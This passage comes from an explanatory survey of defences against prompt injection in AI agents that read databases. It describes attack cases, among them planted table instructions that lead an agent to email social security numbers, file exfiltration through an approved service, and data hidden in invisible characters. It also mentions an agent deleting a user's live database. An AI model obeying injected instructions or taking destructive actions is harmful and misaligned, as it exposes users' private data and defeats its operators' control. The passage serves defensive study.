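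Row limits slow down theft. At 100 rows per query, copying 10,000 customer records takes 100 queries, which gives the shop more chance to notice. However, a single row is enough if it holds a password.

### Restricting what the assistant can read

An injection can't leak data that the assistant never receives. The simplest control is a database view that exposes only certain columns and rows. The shop could create a view with each ticket's date, subject and text, and let the assistant's database role read only that view. The assistant then couldn't read the payment table, whatever query the model wrote. But if the assistant has to answer questions about payments, the view must include some payment data, and an attacker can use an injection to request the same data.

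Row-level security is more flexible because the rows it shows depend on the user. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, such as "the customer on this row is the current customer", and the database applies the condition to every query from the accounts it covers. Pedro and colleagues achieved a similar effect by rewriting the model's queries outside the database.

This could work well when the assistant handles one ticket at a time. If the database shows it only the rows of the customer who filed that ticket, an injection can steal only the attacker's own data. The shop's software has to set the customer's identity where the model's SQL can't change it, because some row-level rules rely on a session setting that a query can alter. The restriction also fails when a support worker asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, since the assistant then needs many customers' rows at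 once.

More generally, these controls don't help when the person using the assistant is allowed to see the private data. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system of three agents. One wrote SQL, another sent email, and an orchestrator assigned their tasks. The SQL agent could read a private table of employees only when a privileged user was asking. An attacker without that privilege planted instructions in a public table and waited for a privileged user to ask about something there. The SQL agent, which then had access to the private table, read everyone's social security numbers and got the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

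Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, varying the attack, the user's question and the size of the database. Only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the access control worked as designed throughout and still failed to protect the data, because the injection used the privileged user's authority.

### Controlling how data flows

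Ordinary permissions determine who may read a table, but not what may happen to the data afterwards. In December 2025, Summers and colleagues proposed data flow control, where an administrator writes rules about which rows may contribute to a result. For prompt injection, they suggest the rule

∀ o ∈ Q(D), ∀ v ∈ D: (v ⇝ o) ⇒ ¬Unsanitised(v).

Here Q(D) is the result of running query Q on database D, and v ⇝ o means that the value v contributed to the output row o. In words, no unchecked text may contribute to a result that goes into the prompt. Each table gets a column that records whether someone or something has checked the row. New rows start as unchecked, and the database drops any output row that depends on an unchecked row.

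The rule would hold back every new support ticket until it passed a check, and a check that reliably caught injections would solve the problem on its own. The rule is more useful for tables where most of the text comes from staff and only a few rows come from outsiders.

To enforce such rules, the database has to know where each output row came from. Database researchers write this as an algebraic expression, with multiplication for rows that the query joined and addition for rows that it combined or that were alternatives. If a total draws on two tickets t₁ and t₂ from the same customer c, the expression could be

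t₁·c + t₂·c or (t₁ + t₂)·c.

The two are equal, but the first has four symbols and the second has three. Databases rearrange queries to run faster, so a rule that counted symbols could give different answers for the same query. Summers avoids this by always expanding the expression into a sum of products before defining what a rule means.

Recording these expressions in full can slow a query by anywhere from 20% to a factor of 10,000. The prototype, Passant, instead rewrites each query so that the query checks the rule as it runs. This added almost no time on five database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server.

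Rules like this can forbid combinations of data that permissions allow. For example, a hospital could let a doctor read customer profiles and health records separately, but join them only where the patient has consented. But the 2026 version still checks one query at a time. The support ticket attack reads the tickets with one query and the private records with another, so neither query combines anything that a rule would forbid.

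Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, extend the checks to an agent's whole session. They record the user's request and every tool's inputs and outputs as database tables, and treat each new tool call as a proposed new row. A rule can then depend on where a value came from. In one shopping task, the agent may buy a product whose number came from the user's order history, but not one whose number came from an advertisement in an email. Another rule lets the agent's final answer include a social security number only if it belongs to the patient the user asked about.

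When a call breaks a rule, the agent receives a message naming the rule and the sources it may use, and can try again. Summers and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks such as shopping. The agent completed 61% of its tasks and no attacks succeeded. Each of the nine other defences they tested either blocked most attacks or let the agent complete many tasks, but none did both.

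The error messages made a large difference to task success. Compared with having no defence, stopping the agent at its first violation lowered task success by 36.2 percentage points, and a generic warning lowered it by 10.5 points. The specific message raised it by 6.5 points. All three versions kept attack success near zero.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. A language model wrote the rules for each task, using examples the researchers had corrected by hand, and the researchers then checked the rules against the benchmark's requirements. A shop would have to write rules for requests it hasn't seen. The AgentDyn tests also used only one fixed type of attack. When a document contained both an injection and information the agent needed, the rule relied on a language model to spot the injection, and an adaptive attacker might fool that model. Rules can also be too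 strict. Kimi K2.5 completed fewer AgentDojo tasks with the rules than without them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's earlier two-model idea. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, but never receives what those calls return. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a security policy before each call.

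For the support worker's request, the program would fetch the open tickets, pass them to the quarantined model for a summary, and display the result. The injected ticket reaches only the quarantined model. It can make the summary false, but it can't add a query for the private records, because the program has already been written. If the program then emails the summary, a policy must still control what the email may contain and who may receive it.

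According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. That result is for a single agent, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together.

In one example, an orchestrator asked a SQL agent for information on job applicants, had a quarantined model summarise it, and pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, including an injection that came from the database, and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which can't include anything derived from a tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's privileged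 model never sees.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on 949 attacks per model, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
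| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The benchmark's fixed attacks hardly worked on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 even without CaMeL, so the reason to use it with current models is its design, which should also hold against untried attacks. The tests used no security policies, so they don't show how well CaMeL controls the data that a permitted call sends out.

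On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. This is partly because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of what each tool returns so that the model could plan for it.

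Task success falls most on tasks that can't be planned in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that most defences it compared kept task success above 50% on AgentDojo, but that every defence built on GPT-4o caused a sharp drop on AgentDyn's less predictable tasks. In the comparison by Summers and colleagues, CaMeL was among the defences that blocked most attacks but completed few tasks. A support assistant that only summarises tickets would be affected little, because it can follow the same short plan every morning. One that investigates complaints would be affected much more, because it has to read each ticket before it can decide what to look up.

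### Closing the ways out

Willison considers outward communication the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, because an assistant can often do its job without it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data. The limits don't depend on a model's judgement, so an injection can't bypass them by persuading the model. OpenAI says an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer, and its head of security says the mode reduces functionality and is not meant for everyone.

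Limiting a model to a list of approved sites may not prevent data theft, because an attacker may be able to use those sites too. In January 2026, the security company Prompt Armor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. In May, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could include images from outside sites, and opening an email could send data to an attacker.

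To block the channels through which data could leak, the shop would have to show the assistant's answers only to staff, as plain text without images or clickable links, and give the assistant no email or web tools in any session where it reads tickets. A support worker could still paste private details into a reply because they had read in the summary that the customer was entitled to them.

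## What can be done when the task requires changes?

A support assistant with read-only access can summarise a complaint, but someone still has to send the reply, issue the refund and close the ticket. If the assistant is to help with these tasks, the shop can lift the read-only restriction, have something other than the model make the changes, or check each change before it takes effect.

Lifting the read-only restriction can be reasonable if the new privilege is narrow. A database role that can change only a ticket's status would let an injection close tickets wrongly, which is annoying but easy to fix. Permission to issue refunds or send replies needs more care.

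### A person makes the change

The assistant can draft a reply or fill in a refund form for a support worker to submit, so the model needs no write access. The protection then depends on the worker's attention, and testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Even an attentive worker can miss some attacks, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an injection can hide stolen data in a drafted email using invisible characters.

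A request can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

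They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With a display that traced the attachment back to the raw rows, the rate was 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. Showing the exact details of the tool call lowered the rate to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a plain log of events lowered it to 32.5%. The log contained the same facts as the display, and the difference between their approval rates could be due to chance.

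### A fixed action makes the change

In the action-selector design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the results. Suppose the shop defines an action that refunds an item. A support worker types a request, the model picks the action and fills in the order number, and ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the right customer and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid. The ticket can't influence any of this because the model never reads it.

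For the same reason, the assistant can't work out from the complaint which item the customer means. Developers also have to write every action in advance, and a sensible request that nobody foresaw will fail. In a case study of an assistant that organises files, this design removed most of the model's ability to find things from a loose description. If customers type the requests themselves, they can ask for any action on the list, so the code must also check who is asking.

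The plan-then-execute design is more flexible. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and may read the results as it goes. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

An attacker can also influence any detail that the plan leaves open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a plan to find some files and move them could put private files on a public network drive. If the shop's plan is to read a ticket and issue a refund, text in the ticket could inflate the amount, so the refund still needs the checks in ordinary code. As with CaMeL, a system built this way cannot add a step, such as looking up a second order, after reading the complaint.

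GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a looser arrangement for agents that work on code repositories. The agent reads through a read-only MCP server and sends its proposed changes to a buffer. After the agent finishes, separate software checks that each change has a permitted type, that there aren't too many changes (a developer might allow three proposed code changes per run), and that the content contains no secrets or unwanted web addresses. The agent can choose freely within those limits, so an injection could still get a single short, false comment published if it contained no links.

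Taking tools away from the planning model doesn't guarantee fewer bad changes. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the planner submits a goal and a quotation from the user, and a small trusted model checks them before writing the tool call itself. When the planner added work that nobody had asked for, this system completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 for a reviewer that could only accept or refuse whole commands. The system did not reduce unauthorised actions, and the experiment did not include a planner under attack.

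### The agent works on a copy

After its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live data, Replit gave every new app separate development and live databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Under the process described in Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent now changes the development database and can only read live data, through a replica. When the developer publishes an update, Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the developer test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval.

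An update carries over changes to the database's structure, such as a new column, but not its rows. This suits someone building an application but doesn't help the support assistant, because closing a ticket changes a row.

Merging rows is harder because the live table keeps changing. If a support worker adds a note to a ticket while the assistant edits a copy of it, writing the copy back could erase the note. A version number on each row would reveal the conflict, but Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a version check also reacts to changes that don't affect the decision. Ideally, the merge should check the facts the change depends on, such as whether the order is still undelivered.

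An approval can go out of date in the same way. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 fixed security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the agent did something the approval did not cover, as when approval to update ticket 42 lets through an update to ticket 99. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, as when someone rewrites a script after a user approves it. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking the approval against the exact change when that change takes effect.

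### Why a sent message cannot be rolled back

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly:

- someone recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is undoing the change can write that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An uncommitted database change normally meets all three conditions, because the database can restore the old values and other users can't yet see the new ones. A sent email fails the last condition, and so does a reply in the shop's ticket table once the transaction commits. The shop can delete the row, but that doesn't undo the disclosure if a customer has already read someone's payment details in it.

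Some irreversible actions can still be compensated for. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after an email and cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. Other actions are reversible only with preparation. Deleting a database destroys the information needed to rebuild it, so *CoAgent* (2026) requires each tool to save such information before it acts. Its software delays emails and payments, which cannot be reversed, until conflicting work by other agents can no longer make an undo necessary.

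Irreversible actions are common among the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in their least reversible class. These labels are drafts. A reviewer who rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance agreed with only 75 of the labels, usually disagreeing because they thought a tool's actions were harder to undo than Waghmare and Sufi had judged.

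### How Cordon stages a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction. Suppose the support worker asks the assistant to answer the ticket about a late delivery and email the customer, and the ticket contains the injection that asks for private records. Cordon would handle this as follows.

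1. The assistant reads the ticket. Cordon gives the text an identifier and records where it came from.
2. The misled assistant queries the private records. The query runs, and Cordon tracks the result as secret.
3. The assistant writes a reply in the ticket. Cordon applies the change to a shadow copy, which the assistant can read back but nobody else can see. It also records that the reply draws on the private records, even if the model has paraphrased them.
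4. The assistant sends the email. Cordon puts it in an outbox instead, with its recipient, its content and a link to the results behind it.
5. At the end of the task, Cordon validates everything together. It finds a path from the private records to a message for an outsider, which the shop's policy forbids.
6. Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the email. If the task had passed, it would have made the reply permanent and released the email.

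The rule for committing a task T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Here C stands for the constraints set by the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy, E for the outward actions, and W and D for local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies those constraints, every outward action is still pending, and Cordon can still undo every local change.

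Cordon has to handle the two kinds of change separately because it can discard a shadow copy at any time but can only delay an email. If the system crashes while sending an email, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

The prototype's shadow copy holds files, so the shop would need to extend it to the ticket table, perhaps by keeping a database transaction open. Cordon also can't roll back changes made by tools whose effects it can't observe. It blocks such tools or records that they ran outside its control.

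### Cordon's test results

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by crossing nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of harm, including changes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent committed a harmful effect in all 45. Adapters that imitated the existing defences stopped the harm before commit in 14 workflows, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it before commit in all 45.

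The comparison favours Cordon because its developers wrote the workflows around failures that its rules describe. Each workflow also seems to have faced an imitation of only one kind of defence, and a combination might have caught more. The developers used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and report no adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew the rules might look for an unmonitored tool or a harmful change that no rule forbids. Still, the result shows that checking a whole task can reveal harm that is not visible in individual calls. In one workflow, a routine helper command changed a sensitive configuration file, and Cordon could detect the change because it appeared in the shadow copy.

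Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent's work could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Two standard ways of restoring files with Git, a version control system, left a median of 73 differences and passed none of the resume checks. A more thorough Git reset passed 12. Rollback is fast partly because Cordon does much of the bookkeeping beforehand. Recovery took about 179 milliseconds including the failed step and the resume check, compared with 100 to 111 for Git. These times are for restoring local files and don't cover messages already sent.

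Staging did not noticeably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. On a subset of one standard benchmark, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of another, it scored 100% in both cases. On the risky workflows, average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when Cordon required approval and approval was always given. That setting produced 45 approval requests in 45 workflows, so careless approval could still undermine the system.

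### What the validator must know

Cordon can block the stolen records because a general policy covers them, but a refund is harder to judge. If the worker asks the assistant to refund an item and text in the ticket leads it to refund too much, refunds are a permitted action, the customer is the right one and no secret leaves the shop. Cordon has a rule against using untrusted text to justify a sensitive change, but the shop can't apply it to every change, because any useful response to a ticket depends on what the ticket says.

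To catch the error, the validator needs to know the correct refund from a source that the attacker can't influence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, build this requirement into a system called EffectMatch. Before the agent acts, the application fixes the approved outcome A, a list of every change the task may make. EffectMatch then observes the actual changes E. It accepts the task only if it can establish that E is complete and

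E = A.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel whatever part of an order they still can. The phone has arrived, but its case hasn't shipped. Rules written for the task take the case's price from the order and set the refund at 35. If the agent's result contains a refund of 36, EffectMatch rejects it, even though the agent cancelled the right item. The agent can't supply the 35 itself, because the check would then compare the agent's work with the agent's own judgment.

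For PostgreSQL, EffectMatch runs the agent's statements in a transaction and holds it open while comparing the changes. This can reveal writes that don't appear in the agent's SQL, such as a notification added by a trigger (a procedure the database runs automatically when a table changes). Checking requests alone isn't enough to catch these writes. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of identical requests, where one request in each pair would also cause a hidden change. The model approved both requests in eight pairs and blocked both in the other 30, so it allowed eight hidden changes and blocked 30 harmless tasks. A better model with the same information would face the same trade-off.

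On three database tasks with independently calculated outcomes, EffectMatch committed all nine correct runs and rejected all 27 faulty ones. On twelve shopping, support and travel tasks, it committed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. It also made no errors in a test with 206 tasks, but the approved outcomes in that test came from earlier correct runs, which a shop wouldn't have for a new request.

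The researchers created these faults by omitting writes or altering values, not by using prompt injections. The same comparison should detect an injection that causes the same wrong change, but an attacker could instead influence what the support worker approves. If the worker believes a ticket's false claim about a £400 refund and enters that amount as approved, EffectMatch will confirm that the assistant paid £400. The shop's software should therefore calculate the refund from the order.

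EffectMatch also can't undo a change on a remote service that offers no way to hold it for inspection. It can only detect the mismatch and stop later steps that depend on it.

A written reply is harder to check this way because there are too many acceptable replies to list. The shop's software can set the recipient and ticket number in advance and insert the refund amount from the database, but a support worker would still have to read the rest for false promises.
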